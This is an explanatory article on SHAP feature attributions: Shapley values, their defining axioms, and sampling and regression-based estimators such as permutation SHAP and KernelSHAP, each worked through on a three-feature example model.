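# SHAP and its regression-based estimators of feature importance

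## What a SHAP value measures

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Such a model takes a row of input features, such as a house's number of rooms and the local crime rate, and returns a number, such as a price. SHAP gives each feature a share of that number. The shares follow a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP and showed that six existing explanation methods all have the same form, a constant plus one term per feature.

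In a linear model such as 4a + 2b + 3c, the coefficients show what each feature does. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that tree ensembles and neural networks can't be read this way because they involve too many operations for anyone to follow. Even a short formula is hard to interpret when features interact. If a model adds 6 to its output only when a and b are both present, the formula doesn't determine how much of the 6 to attribute to a.

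### A prediction and its reference

A SHAP value is the amount by which one feature moved one prediction away from a base prediction. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Shapley values*, a University of Washington lecture, use a model that predicts a neighbourhood's median house price from 14 features. Their chart for a single neighbourhood starts at the base prediction and ends at the model's prediction for that neighbourhood, with one step up or down for each feature. The steps are in the unit of the model's output, and a negative step means that the feature lowered the prediction.

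These steps describe the model, not the housing market. A large negative value for the crime rate means the model's output fell when it received that crime rate. Whether prices would rise if crime fell is a causal question. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, that attributions can be used to answer it only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors seldom state.

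Measuring a feature's effect requires comparing the model's output with and without it. SHAP does this using terms from Shapley's theory, which Chen and colleagues introduce with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. In SHAP, the features correspond to the employees and the model's output to the profit. A *coalition* is a set of features that keep their actual values while the others are treated as absent. The *value function*, v(S), is the model's output for coalition S after some rule has filled in the absent features. The *marginal contribution* of feature i to S is the change in v when i joins S, or v(S with i) minus v(S).

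The filling-in rule is necessary because most models cannot run on a row with missing values. The simplest rule takes those values from *background data*, which may be one reference row or many. With one row, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest take the reference row's values. With many rows, v(S) is the average of the outputs computed this way for each row. The reference output is v of the empty coalition, in which every feature comes from the background data. There are other rules, including the one in Lundberg and Lee's original definition, and researchers disagree about which is right, but everything in this section holds for any v.

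### A model with three features

The example model is f = 4a + 2b + 3c + 6ab. The row to explain has a = b = c = 1, and the reference row is all zeros. Capital letters stand for the features as members of a coalition.

| Coalition | Input to the model (a, b, c) | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| AB | (1, 1, 0) | 12 |
| AC | (1, 0, 1) | 7 |
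| BC | (0, 1, 1) | 5 |
| ABC | (1, 1, 1) | 15 |

The task is to divide the prediction of 15 among the features, given a reference output of 0. Removing each feature in turn from the full set and measuring the loss assigns too much, 21 in total. The output drops by 10 without A (from 15 to 5), by 8 without B, and by 3 without C. The extra 6 comes from the term 6ab, an *interaction*, meaning a part of v that appears only when two or more features are present together. Removing either A or B eliminates the whole interaction, so this method counts the 6 twice.

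Adding each feature on its own to the empty coalition errs the other way. A adds 4, B adds 2 and C adds 3, for a total of 9, which leaves out the extra 6 that A and B produce together. Comparing coalitions with and without A therefore gives no single answer, because A adds 4 to a coalition that lacks B and 10 to one that has it.

Adding the features one at a time gives steps that sum to 15, but the size of each step can depend on the order. In the order A, B, C, the steps are 4, 8 and 3, and in the order B, A, C, they are 2 for B, 10 for A and 3 for C. A and B each get more credit when they come second. In a real model, the order can even change a contribution's sign. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* shows this for the contributions of fare and class to one prediction, and averages the contributions over several orders to address it.

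### The Shapley formula

Shapley's solution is to average over all the orders. In Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, the value is a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random: line the players up in a random order, every order equally likely, and record what each one adds to those already there. For a set N of n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

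φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution. The first is its weight, and it is simply the chance that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. Sarpong and Commey give the count: there are |S|! ways to arrange the members of S, then comes i, then (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the rest, out of n! orders altogether.

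In a random order, feature i is equally likely to be in any position, so the number of features ahead of it is equally likely to be any value from 0 to n − 1. Given that number, every coalition of that size that leaves out i is equally likely to be the one ahead of it. The SHAP value can therefore be computed by averaging the marginal contributions within each coalition size, then taking the plain average of those averages. The factorial weight on each coalition is equal to 1/n, for the size, times 1 over the number of coalitions of that size that leave out i.

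In Shapley's 1967 example, a landlord owns a cornfield, the other n − 1 players are peasants who own no land, and the crop's value depends on how many of them work. When the landlord arrives in position k, he joins k − 1 peasants and adds the whole value of the crop they can grow. His value is the average of these amounts over the n positions. He adds the same amount to every coalition of a given size, so the first of the two averages needs no calculation.

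In the three-feature model the first average matters only for coalitions of size one.

| Feature | Joins no other feature | Joins one other feature | Joins both others | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 2 | (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 3 | (3 + 3) / 2 = 3 | 3 | 3 |

The values 7, 5 and 3 add up to 15. The coefficients are 4, 2 and 3, so A and B each gain half of the interaction.

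A flat average over all coalitions, regardless of size, gives the Banzhaf value, which Sarpong and Commey list among the alternatives to Shapley's. For this model it also gives 7, 5 and 3, because no interaction involves more than two features. If we add a term 12abc, the two rules give different results. Only one of the four coalitions that A can join contains both B and C, so a flat average gives A a quarter of the 12, which is 3. B and C also get 3 each, which leaves 3 of the 12 unassigned. Shapley's weights give the coalition of the other two features a third of the total weight, so each feature receives 4 and the full 12 is assigned.

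The weights also become very uneven as n grows. With 20 features, the empty coalition carries 1/20 of the weight in a feature's average, as much as all 92,378 coalitions of size 10 that leave the feature out carry together. A method that uses only some of the coalitions has to account for this.

### Four properties that fix the formula

A SHAP value is a Shapley value computed from a function v that describes one prediction of a model, so it has the properties that Shapley values have for any v.

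- **Efficiency.** The values add up to v(all features) minus v(no features). In any single order the steps lead from the reference output to the prediction, so they have this sum, and averaging over orders preserves it. Lundberg and Lee call the property *local accuracy*.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal values.
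- **Null player.** A feature that never changes v receives zero.
- **Additivity.** If v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values for the two parts.

Additivity is the least intuitive of these properties and the most useful in calculation. The example is the sum of 4a + 2b + 3c and 6ab. The first part has no interactions, so its values are 4, 2 and 3. In the second part, C is a null player and gets 0, while A and B are symmetric and their values must sum to 6 by efficiency, so each gets 3. Adding the parts gives 7, 5 and 3 again, without listing orders or computing factorials.

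The same argument shows that no other rule has all four properties. Any value function that is zero for the empty coalition is a weighted sum of pieces, each of which equals 1 when a particular set of features is present and 0 otherwise. For each piece, the null-player property assigns zero to features outside the set, while symmetry and efficiency require an equal split among the features in the set. Additivity, in a slightly stronger form that covers weighted sums, then determines each feature's value for the whole function. Sarpong and Commey sketch this proof, which goes back to Shapley's 1953 paper.

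Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from local accuracy and two further conditions. *Missingness* requires that a feature absent from the input get no credit. *Consistency* requires that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same for every coalition, the feature's value does not fall.

All of this takes v as given. If the model and the row stay the same but the reference row changes from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), A has the same value in both rows and never changes the output. B always adds 8, since the interaction now needs only b, and C still adds 3. The SHAP values are 0, 8 and 3, which sum to 11, the difference between the new reference output of 4 and the prediction of 15. Both these values and the earlier ones satisfy every property above, because the theorem singles out one division for each value function but doesn't determine which value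 function to use. The null-player property also applies to v, not to the model's formula. Chen and colleagues note that under some filling-in rules, a feature the model never uses can still change v and so receive credit.

When the background data has many rows, v is the average of the value functions for the separate rows. By additivity, each SHAP value is then the average of the values obtained from each background row alone, and some algorithms compute it that way.

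### Importance for one prediction and for a dataset

Each calculation so far explains the prediction for a single row. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) distinguishes this individualized importance from global importance, which concerns the model's behaviour over an entire dataset. People often say "feature importance" without specifying which they mean, but the two can rank features differently.

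A feature's global importance is usually calculated by taking its SHAP value for every row, dropping the signs, and averaging. The documentation for the bar plot in the SHAP software package defines global importance as this mean absolute SHAP value. If the signs were kept, a feature that adds 5 to half of the predictions and subtracts 5 from the rest would score zero.

Suppose the dataset for the running example has three rows, with the reference row again all zeros.

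| Row (a, b, c) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 3.67 | 2.33 | 3 |

C is the least important feature for the first row, yet it ranks above B over the dataset because it contributes to every row.

An average also mixes the size of an effect with how common it is. A blood test that adds 10 to the predicted risk of one patient in a hundred, and nothing for anyone else, has the same mean absolute value as a feature that adds 0.1 for everybody. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in a model of mortality risk that they trained on 14,407 people and 79 features. They drew a bar chart of the average magnitudes next to a plot with one dot per person. Many medical test values had low global importance in the bar chart but long tails in the dot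 plot, because they mattered a great deal for particular individuals.

Mean absolute SHAP measures how much a feature changes the predictions, whether or not the changes make them more accurate. A separate measure, SAGE, deals with accuracy. Sarpong and Commey describe it as Shapley's formula applied to the model's average error over a dataset instead of to a single prediction.

### Why most SHAP values are estimates

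The running example needed eight values of v, one for each coalition. Each feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so n features form 2ⁿ coalitions. Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, 30 form more than a billion, and the 79 features of the mortality model would form about 6 × 10²³.

Each coalition can require one run of the model per background row. With 20 features and 100 background rows, the exact values for a single prediction take 104,857,600 runs, or about 29 hours at a thousand runs a second. Covert and Lee, like Sarpong and Commey, put the limit of exact calculation at around 20 features. This is a rule of thumb, since the same calculation would take under 20 minutes with a single reference row. Still, a faster computer would make only a few more features feasible.

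A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the obstacle for models in general. Computing Shapley values is NP-hard, a result that *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes to Deng and Papadimitriou (1994). No known algorithm for an NP-hard problem avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. However, linear models and decision trees have fast exact algorithms under some value functions.

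In all other cases, one uses an *estimator*, a procedure that computes approximate Shapley values from some of the coalitions. Its *budget*, m, is the number of coalitions on which it evaluates v. Many estimators average a random selection of marginal contributions. Others use *least squares*, the standard way of fitting a simple function to data. It chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the function and the data. For example, the constant that best fits the numbers 4 and 10 is 7, with squared gaps of 9 and 9. *Weighted* least squares makes some gaps count more than others. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, fits a sum of one term per feature to values of v. It weights the coalitions so that the fitted coefficients are Shapley values.

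Estimators that choose coalitions at random give different answers on different runs, and their error has two parts. *Bias* is the error that remains after averaging over many runs. *Variance* is the spread between runs, measured as the average squared distance from their mean. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias.

The running example, in which the value of A is 7, shows the difference. One estimator draws a single random order and returns what A adds in it, which is 4 if A comes before B and 10 if it comes after. The two outcomes are equally likely and average to 7, so this estimator is *unbiased*, and its variance is 9. A second estimator always removes A from the full set and returns 10. It has no variance but a bias of 3, so both estimators have an expected squared error of 9. Averaging the first over nine independent random orders keeps it unbiased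 and reduces its variance to 1, while repeating the removal nine times still gives 10, so the second estimator's squared error stays at 9. An estimator is *consistent* if its error shrinks towards zero as the budget grows, so only the first is consistent.

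## Estimating contributions by sampling (1953 to 2016)

Shapley's formula entered statistics as a way to address a problem in regression. When two predictors carry much of the same information (multicollinearity), their coefficients no longer show which matters. In *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) note that a useful predictor can appear to contribute negatively to the fit. They use the Shapley value to divide the fit among the predictors instead.

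### Retraining on every subset of features

In this approach v(S) is R², the share of the outcome's variation that a regression explains when it has only the predictors in S. Pintér's *Regression games* gives an example with three predictors. Alone, the first explains none of the variation, the second explains 1/4 and the third explains 1/3. Together they explain 2/5. Their Shapley values are about 0.02, 0.17 and 0.21. The first predictor's value is above zero because adding it to the second raises the explained share from 1/4 to 1/3. None of the values can be negative, because adding a predictor never makes a least-squares regression fit its data worse.

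Lipovetsky and Conklin did not know that the idea had been used before. Pintér writes that Chevan and Sutherland divided R² in the same way in 1991 without recognizing the Shapley value, and Stufken pointed out the connection a year later.

R² measures the fit to a whole dataset. Lundberg and Lee, who call the approach *Shapley regression values*, describe a version for a single prediction, where v(S) is the output for that row from a model trained only on the features in S. Both versions need a separate model for every coalition.

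Retraining also changes what v describes. Suppose two features are nearly identical and the original model uses only the first. A model retrained without the first will rely on the second, so the second gets credit for a prediction that the original model made without it.

### Replacing retraining with averaging

Štrumbelj and Kononenko, two computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, also retrained the model in their 2009 method for explaining classifiers. They dropped retraining in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010) because it required the original training data and tied the explanation to one learning algorithm. Their new method keeps the model unchanged, gives the absent features other values, and averages the outputs. Lundberg and Lee call the results *Shapley sampling values*.

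Earlier general-purpose methods altered one feature at a time. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show how this fails with a model that returns 1 if either of two binary inputs is 1. At the input (1, 1), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both features score zero. With all four possible inputs equally likely, v is 3/4 for the empty coalition and 1 for every other. Each feature therefore adds 1/4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/8. Removing one feature at a time misses this effect entirely, whereas in the running example it counted the interaction twice.

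The 2010 method treats every possible feature value as equally likely. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, allow other distributions if the features are independent. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, find it somewhat unclear which distribution the two papers are meant to use.

In 2016, Datta and others published *Quantitative Input Influence*, a framework whose sampling method Lundberg and Lee describe as nearly identical. The method fills in absent features differently, drawing each one separately from its own distribution in the data. Merrick and Taly compare the two rules on a toy model that recommends hiring a mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. In their data, 90% of applicants are male and 50% are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, Quantitative Input Influence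 assigns 0.075 to being male and 0.475 to lifting, while the uniform rule assigns 0.375 to each. These values are exact, so more sampling would not remove the difference.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, extended Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method to unify and justify a wide range of other interpretation methods.

### Permutation sampling

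Averaging over data removes the retraining but leaves 2ⁿ coalitions. *Permutation sampling* avoids most of them by using a random selection of orders. Štrumbelj and Kononenko credit Castro and colleagues (2008) with the basic algorithm:

1. Draw an order of the features at random, with every order equally likely.
2. Compute v for the empty coalition.
3. Add the features one at a time in that order. After each addition, compute v again and record the change as the contribution of the feature that has just joined.
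4. Repeat with new orders, then average the recorded changes for each feature.

Three draws for the running example might go as follows.

| Order | v at each step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 0, 3, 5, 15 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0, 4, 7, 15 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 0, 2, 12, 15 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The exact values are 7 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C. A contributes 4 when it comes before B and 10 when it comes after. It came after B in two of the three sampled orders, so its estimate is 1 too high and B's is 1 too low. The estimates still add up to 15. C has no interactions, so any single order gives its exact value.

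The estimator is unbiased because every order is equally likely, and averaging over k independent orders divides the variance by k. The typical error therefore falls as 1/√k, so each extra decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many orders. For A, whose single-order variance is 9, the typical error is 3/√k, or 0.3 after 100 orders and 0.03 after 10,000.

One order requires n + 1 values of v. The first and last belong to the empty and full coalitions, which are the same every time, so each later order needs only n − 1 new values. Each new value requires running the model once per background row.

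Štrumbelj and Kononenko sample the background data too, so the number of model runs per sample doesn't depend on the size of that data. To estimate the contribution of feature i, they draw a random order of the features and one background row, then build two inputs. Both inputs use the actual values of the features before i in the order and the background row's values for the features after it. Feature i takes its actual value in one input and the background row's value in the other. The difference between the model's two outputs is one sample of the contribution. The estimate remains unbiased, but sampling the row adds variance. Each feature also needs its own samples. With n features, one sample for each takes 2n runs, compared with n + 1 for a pass through a whole order with one background row, and the separate estimates may not add up to the correct total.

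The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate depends on their variance. If the model returns a probability, each sample lies between −1 and 1, so the variance is at most 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that in this worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature keep the error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of features. The highest variance they measured for any feature in 23 datasets was 0.44, which lowers the requirement to under 30,000 samples. In their tests on small synthetic datasets, about a thousand samples per feature gave fairly low errors.

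The total computation still grows with the number of features. For a heart arrhythmia dataset with 279 features, explaining one prediction of a boosted classifier took more than an hour on an ordinary laptop of the time.

In their later paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko use a first round of samples to estimate each feature's variance, then give each further sample to the feature whose expected error it would reduce the most. In the running example, C always contributes 3, so it would get no samples after the first round. They also replace ordinary random numbers with a Sobol sequence, which covers the range of possibilities more evenly.

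### Forward and backward orders

The error in the running example disappears if we follow each random order with its reverse and average the two results. A comes before B in one order and after it in the other, so its estimate is always (4 + 10) / 2 = 7.

In *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations*, Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove that averaging over one ordering and its reverse gives exact Shapley values whenever no interaction involves more than two features. The manual for the SHAP package had already stated this, but they could find no published proof. The result holds because a two-feature interaction goes entirely to whichever feature arrives second, so each feature gets half when the two orderings are averaged.

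Interactions among three features do not cancel in this way. If the model also contains the term 12abc, the last of the three features to arrive receives the whole 12. The order A, B, C gives it to C, and the reverse order gives it to A. Averaged over this pair, A and C receive 6 each from the term and B receives nothing. The correct share is 4 each, which the estimates approach only as more pairs are sampled.

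A pair uses 2n coalitions, including the empty and full ones. That is six of the eight possible coalitions in the running example, but only 158 of the 2^79 in the mortality model, which has 79 features.

Errors also stay within groups of features that interact. Mayer and Wüthrich show that if v is a sum of functions, each depending on a separate group of features, even one order gives each group the correct total. They test this on five features, of which the first two interact only with each other. One pair of orders gives the exact contributions of those two. It estimates the fourth feature's contribution as 1.48 instead of 0.60, but errors in the third and fifth offset this, so the total for the last three is correct.

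This estimator is now usually called *permutation SHAP*, and the SHAP package includes an optimized implementation. It needs only a model's outputs, so it can explain any model that returns a number. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) call it the most popular Monte Carlo method (one that estimates an average from random draws) for Shapley values. Mayer and Wüthrich report that practitioners tend to prefer it to KernelSHAP, though their own comparisons don't clearly support the preference.

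Witter and colleagues ran the package's version on eight datasets with a budget of 40n coalitions, enough for about 20 pairs. The squared error relative to the squared size of the true values averaged 0.0015, but ranged from 0.00000002 on a real-estate dataset to 0.006 on one about bicycle hire. One would expect a range this wide if the models differ in how much they rely on interactions among three or more features.

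### Maximum sample reuse

A pass through an order uses each v(S) in at most two differences, one for the feature that has just joined and one for the feature that joins next. The *maximum sample reuse* estimator instead uses every v(S) for all n features. It was first applied to Banzhaf values, but Witter and colleagues give a general form that covers Shapley values.

It starts by splitting each marginal contribution in Shapley's formula into its two halves. Write w(s) = s! (n − s − 1)! / n! for the weight that the formula gives to a coalition of size s. Then

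φᵢ = Σ w(|S| − 1) v(S) − Σ w(|S|) v(S)

where the first sum runs over the coalitions that contain i and the second over those that don't. Every coalition now appears once, with a positive weight if i belongs to it and a negative weight if not. To estimate the sum, draw coalitions at random, multiply each v(S) by its weight, divide by the probability of drawing S, and average. The same draws serve every feature, since only the weights change.

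In the running example, suppose each of the eight coalitions has probability 1/8. A single draw then gives one of these estimates for A.

| Coalition | v | Weight for A | Estimate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 1/3 | 10.67 |
| B | 2 | −1/6 | −2.67 |
| C | 3 | −1/6 | −4 |
| AB | 12 | 1/6 | 16 |
| AC | 7 | 1/6 | 9.33 |
| BC | 5 | −1/3 | −13.33 |
| ABC | 15 | 1/3 | 40 |

The last column averages 7, so the estimator is unbiased, but its variance is about 233, compared with 9 for a single random order. An order takes more computation because it needs two new values of v here, but with the same number of evaluations, maximum sample reuse still has about thirteen times the variance of permutation sampling.

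This happens because no single draw in maximum sample reuse compares two coalitions. Permutation sampling subtracts v(S) from v(S with i), so whatever the two values have in common cancels immediately. Maximum sample reuse adds large positive and negative numbers that cancel only over many draws. Its variance therefore depends on the squares of the values v(S), while the variance of permutation sampling depends on the squared differences between the values of neighbouring coalitions. Witter and colleagues note that these squared differences are generally much smaller.

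Adding 100 to every output of the example model, for instance, changes no marginal contribution, so the Shapley values remain 7, 5 and 3, and the variance of a single order remains 9. But the variance of a single maximum-sample-reuse draw rises from 233 to about 50,000. Subtracting the reference output from v beforehand would bring the variance back to 233 but no lower, because the reference output in the original example was already zero. Recent estimators instead subtract a surrogate, a simpler function that approximates v and whose Shapley values are easy to compute, so that only the remainder needs sampling.

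Regression is another way to use each v(S) in estimating every feature's contribution. Charnes and others showed in 1988 that Shapley values solve a least-squares problem. Lundberg and Lee later arrived at an equivalent result from LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model around it.

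## KernelSHAP and weighted regression (2017)

LIME, which Ribeiro and others introduced in 2016, removes random sets of features from the row being explained, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear function to the results. The function's coefficients are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee found how to weight the samples in this fit so that the coefficients are Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, estimates the values of all n features in a single regression.

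### One form for six methods

LIME fits its linear function to switches, not to the original inputs. Each switch is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. For text, a switch can stand for a word. For an image it stands for a patch of pixels, and LIME replaces an absent patch with an average of the neighbouring pixels. A setting of the switches is a coalition, so the fitted function has the form

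g(S) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ

where the sum runs over the features in S. Lundberg and Lee call any method that explains a prediction with such a function an *additive feature attribution method*.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" classes six earlier methods as additive feature attribution methods. Three of them, Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence, come from game theory and qualify because Shapley values add up to the prediction. LIME qualifies because it explains each prediction with a linear model. DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, compares each input with a reference value and passes the differences back through the layers, so that the scores add up to the change in the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero.

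Sharing this form is a weak condition, since any method that returns a constant and one number per feature meets it. Lundberg and Lee's argument depends on a theorem that, within this class, only Shapley values satisfy all three of local accuracy, missingness and consistency. All six methods satisfy missingness, so any of them that doesn't return Shapley values would have to violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

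The theorem is false as they state it, because it also needs symmetry. The game theorist H. Peyton Young had proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a condition much like consistency. Lundberg and Lee listed symmetry among their conditions in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, but dropped it in 2017, saying that consistency implies it. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives a counterexample, which uses the same order of the features for every model and gives each feature what it adds in that order. In the running example, the order A, B, C gives 4, 8 and 3. These numbers add up to 15, and a feature's number can't fall if all its marginal contributions rise, but the numbers aren't the Shapley values.

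In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, van Batenburg (2025) shows that the mistake is in a step of the proof that swaps two features, which is valid only if symmetry already holds. He also shows that the Shapley formula printed with the theorem fails local accuracy because it combines the weight for a feature joining S with the contribution of a feature already in S. Restoring symmetry and correcting the formula repair the theorem, and neither error affects the regression.

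### What LIME's weights return

LIME chooses its linear function by minimizing a weighted sum of squared gaps between g and the model's outputs, plus a penalty for complexity. Coalitions closer to the row being explained get more weight, which is sensible for imitating the model locally. Lundberg and Lee point out, however, that LIME's weights and penalty are rules of thumb. The result generally isn't a set of Shapley values.

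In the running example, suppose each absent feature halves a coalition's weight, so the full row has weight 1 and the reference row has weight 1/8. Without a penalty, the best-fitting function has coefficients 8, 6 and 3 and a constant of −2.67. The coefficients add up to 17, but they should add up to 15, the difference between the prediction and the reference output. Even with the constant included, the function gives 14.33 for the full row.

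A and B each receive 4 from the interaction, although it is worth only 6 in total. The weights favour coalitions in which most features are present, and removing either A or B from these usually eliminates the whole interaction. If the weights fall off more steeply, the coefficients approach 10, 8 and 3, the losses from removing each feature from the full set. A very local fit therefore counts the interaction twice, which Shapley's average avoids.

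### The Shapley kernel

Lundberg and Lee's second theorem gives the weights that do return Shapley values. The regression has no penalty and minimizes

Σ π(S) × [ v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ ]²

where the outer sum runs over all coalitions and the inner one over the features in S. A coalition of s features has weight

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. This set of weights is the *Shapley kernel*.

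For the empty coalition and the full one, the formula divides by zero, so their weights are infinite. The fit must therefore match both exactly, which imposes two constraints:

- φ₀ = v(no features)
- φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(all features) − v(no features)

The second constraint is efficiency. A program can use the constraints to eliminate two of the unknowns, as Lundberg and Lee suggest, or it can replace the infinite weights with a large number. A demonstration in the SHAP documentation uses 10,000. In the running example, that value would shift the constant by about 0.0002.

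The kernel gives the same weight to coalitions of size s and n − s. For 20 features, it looks like this:

| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Weight of the whole size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 19 | 20 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 2 or 18 | 190 | 0.0028 | 0.53 |
| 3 or 17 | 1,140 | 0.00033 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000001 | 0.19 |

With 20 features, KernelSHAP gives a coalition of one feature nearly 50,000 times the weight of a coalition of ten. It gives the same high weight to a coalition of 19, which shows how the model's output changes without the one missing feature. LIME's weights favour only coalitions near the full row.

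Lundberg and Lee published this kernel in their 2016 paper. They write in a footnote that they came across the least-squares result of Charnes and others, from econometrics, only while preparing the 2017 paper. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2021) list several other works that fit simple functions to the values of coalitions, and note that different weights produce different known solutions.

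### Solving the running example by hand

With three features, the kernel gives 2 / (3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3 for a coalition of one and 2 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1/3 for a coalition of two. All six weights are equal, so they don't affect the answer. The constant is 0 and the three values must add up to 15. Writing a, b and c for the values of A, B and C, the task is to minimize

(a − 4)² + (b − 2)² + (c − 3)² + (a + b − 12)² + (a + c − 7)² + (b + c − 5)²

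The constraint simplifies the last three terms. Since a + b = 15 − c, the term for AB becomes (3 − c)². In the same way, the term for AC becomes (8 − b)² and the term for BC becomes (10 − a)². The sum is now

(a − 4)² + (a − 10)² + (b − 2)² + (b − 8)² + 2(c − 3)²

Each value can be chosen separately. The best a is the average of 4 and 10, which is 7. The best b is the average of 2 and 8, which is 5, and the best c is 3. These add up to 15, so they satisfy the constraint, and they are the Shapley values.

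The fitted function still misses most of the six coalitions.

| Coalition | v | Fitted value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| AB | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| AC | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| BC | 5 | 8 | 3 |

A sum of separate feature terms can't reproduce an interaction between features, so KernelSHAP's linear function can't fully match a model that has interactions, however many coalitions the regression uses. This is true even when the regression uses every coalition, which makes the Shapley values exact.

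### Why the regression works for any model

Lundberg and Lee give an informal reason for expecting such a result. Shapley's formula is a difference between averages, and an average is the least-squares estimate of a set of numbers. A proof needs more, but it is short if the kernel is first rewritten as

π(S) = 1 / [ n × C(n − 2, s − 1) ]

For any two features i and j, C(n − 2, s − 1) coalitions of size s contain i but not j. Their kernel weights sum to 1/n for every s, so the kernel gives every coalition size equal importance when comparing two features.

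At the best fit, no small change to the values that preserves their total can reduce the squared gaps. Consider raising φᵢ slightly and lowering φⱼ by the same amount. The fitted value changes only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two. These coalitions form pairs, T with i and T with j, where T contains neither feature. For the change to bring no improvement, the weighted gaps must have the same sum on both sides:

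Σ π × [ v(T with i) − g(T with i) ] = Σ π × [ v(T with j) − g(T with j) ]

Within every pair, the two fitted values differ by φᵢ − φⱼ. Rearranging gives

φᵢ − φⱼ = the average of v(T with i) − v(T with j)

where the average is first taken within each size of T, and then over the n − 1 possible sizes.

Shapley values satisfy the same equation. Let t be the size of T. Shapley's formula for i gives weight t! (n − t − 1)! / n! to adding i to T, and weight (t + 1)! (n − t − 2)! / n! to adding i to T with j. The formula for j has the same weights. Subtracting the formula for j from the formula for i cancels v(T) and v(T with both), and leaves v(T with i) − v(T with j) multiplied by the sum of the two weights. That sum is 1 / [(n − 1) × C(n − 2, t)], so the difference between the two Shapley values is again an average within each size of T and then over the n − 1 sizes.

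The regression and Shapley's formula therefore give the same difference between the values of any two features. Both sets of values also have the same total, because of efficiency, so they must be identical.

In the running example, A and B differ by v(A) − v(B) = 2 when T is empty and by v(AC) − v(BC) = 2 when T contains C. The average is 2, which equals the difference between their values of 7 and 5. For A and C, the differences are 1 and 7, and their average is 4.

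The proof that Lundberg and Lee submitted with their paper to the machine-learning conference NIPS was less complete. In the reviews that NIPS (2017) published, one reviewer objected that their computer check compared the two sets of values for only one model. The reviewer said it should have compared the coefficients that the two methods apply to v, which would cover every model with that number of features. The reviewer later wrote that Lundberg and Lee had dealt with the concerns. Van Batenburg still finds the published proof incomplete and supplies a full one. He solves the regression with matrices, finds the coefficient on each v(S), and confirms that it matches Shapley's formula.

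### Fitting a sample of coalitions

The complete regression requires v for all 2ⁿ coalitions, so it needs no fewer model evaluations than Shapley's formula. KernelSHAP reduces the number of evaluations by fitting the same function to fewer coalitions. It does this in four steps.

1. Compute v for the empty coalition and the full one. These two values fix the constant and the total.
2. Draw m coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel. This amounts to drawing a size s with probability proportional to 1 / [s(n − s)], and then any coalition of that size with equal probability.
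3. For each coalition, fill in the absent features from the background data, run the model and average the outputs to get v.
4. Find the values φ₁, …, φₙ that have the required total and minimize the squared gaps over the sampled coalitions. Every draw counts equally, since the probabilities in step 2 already reflect the kernel.

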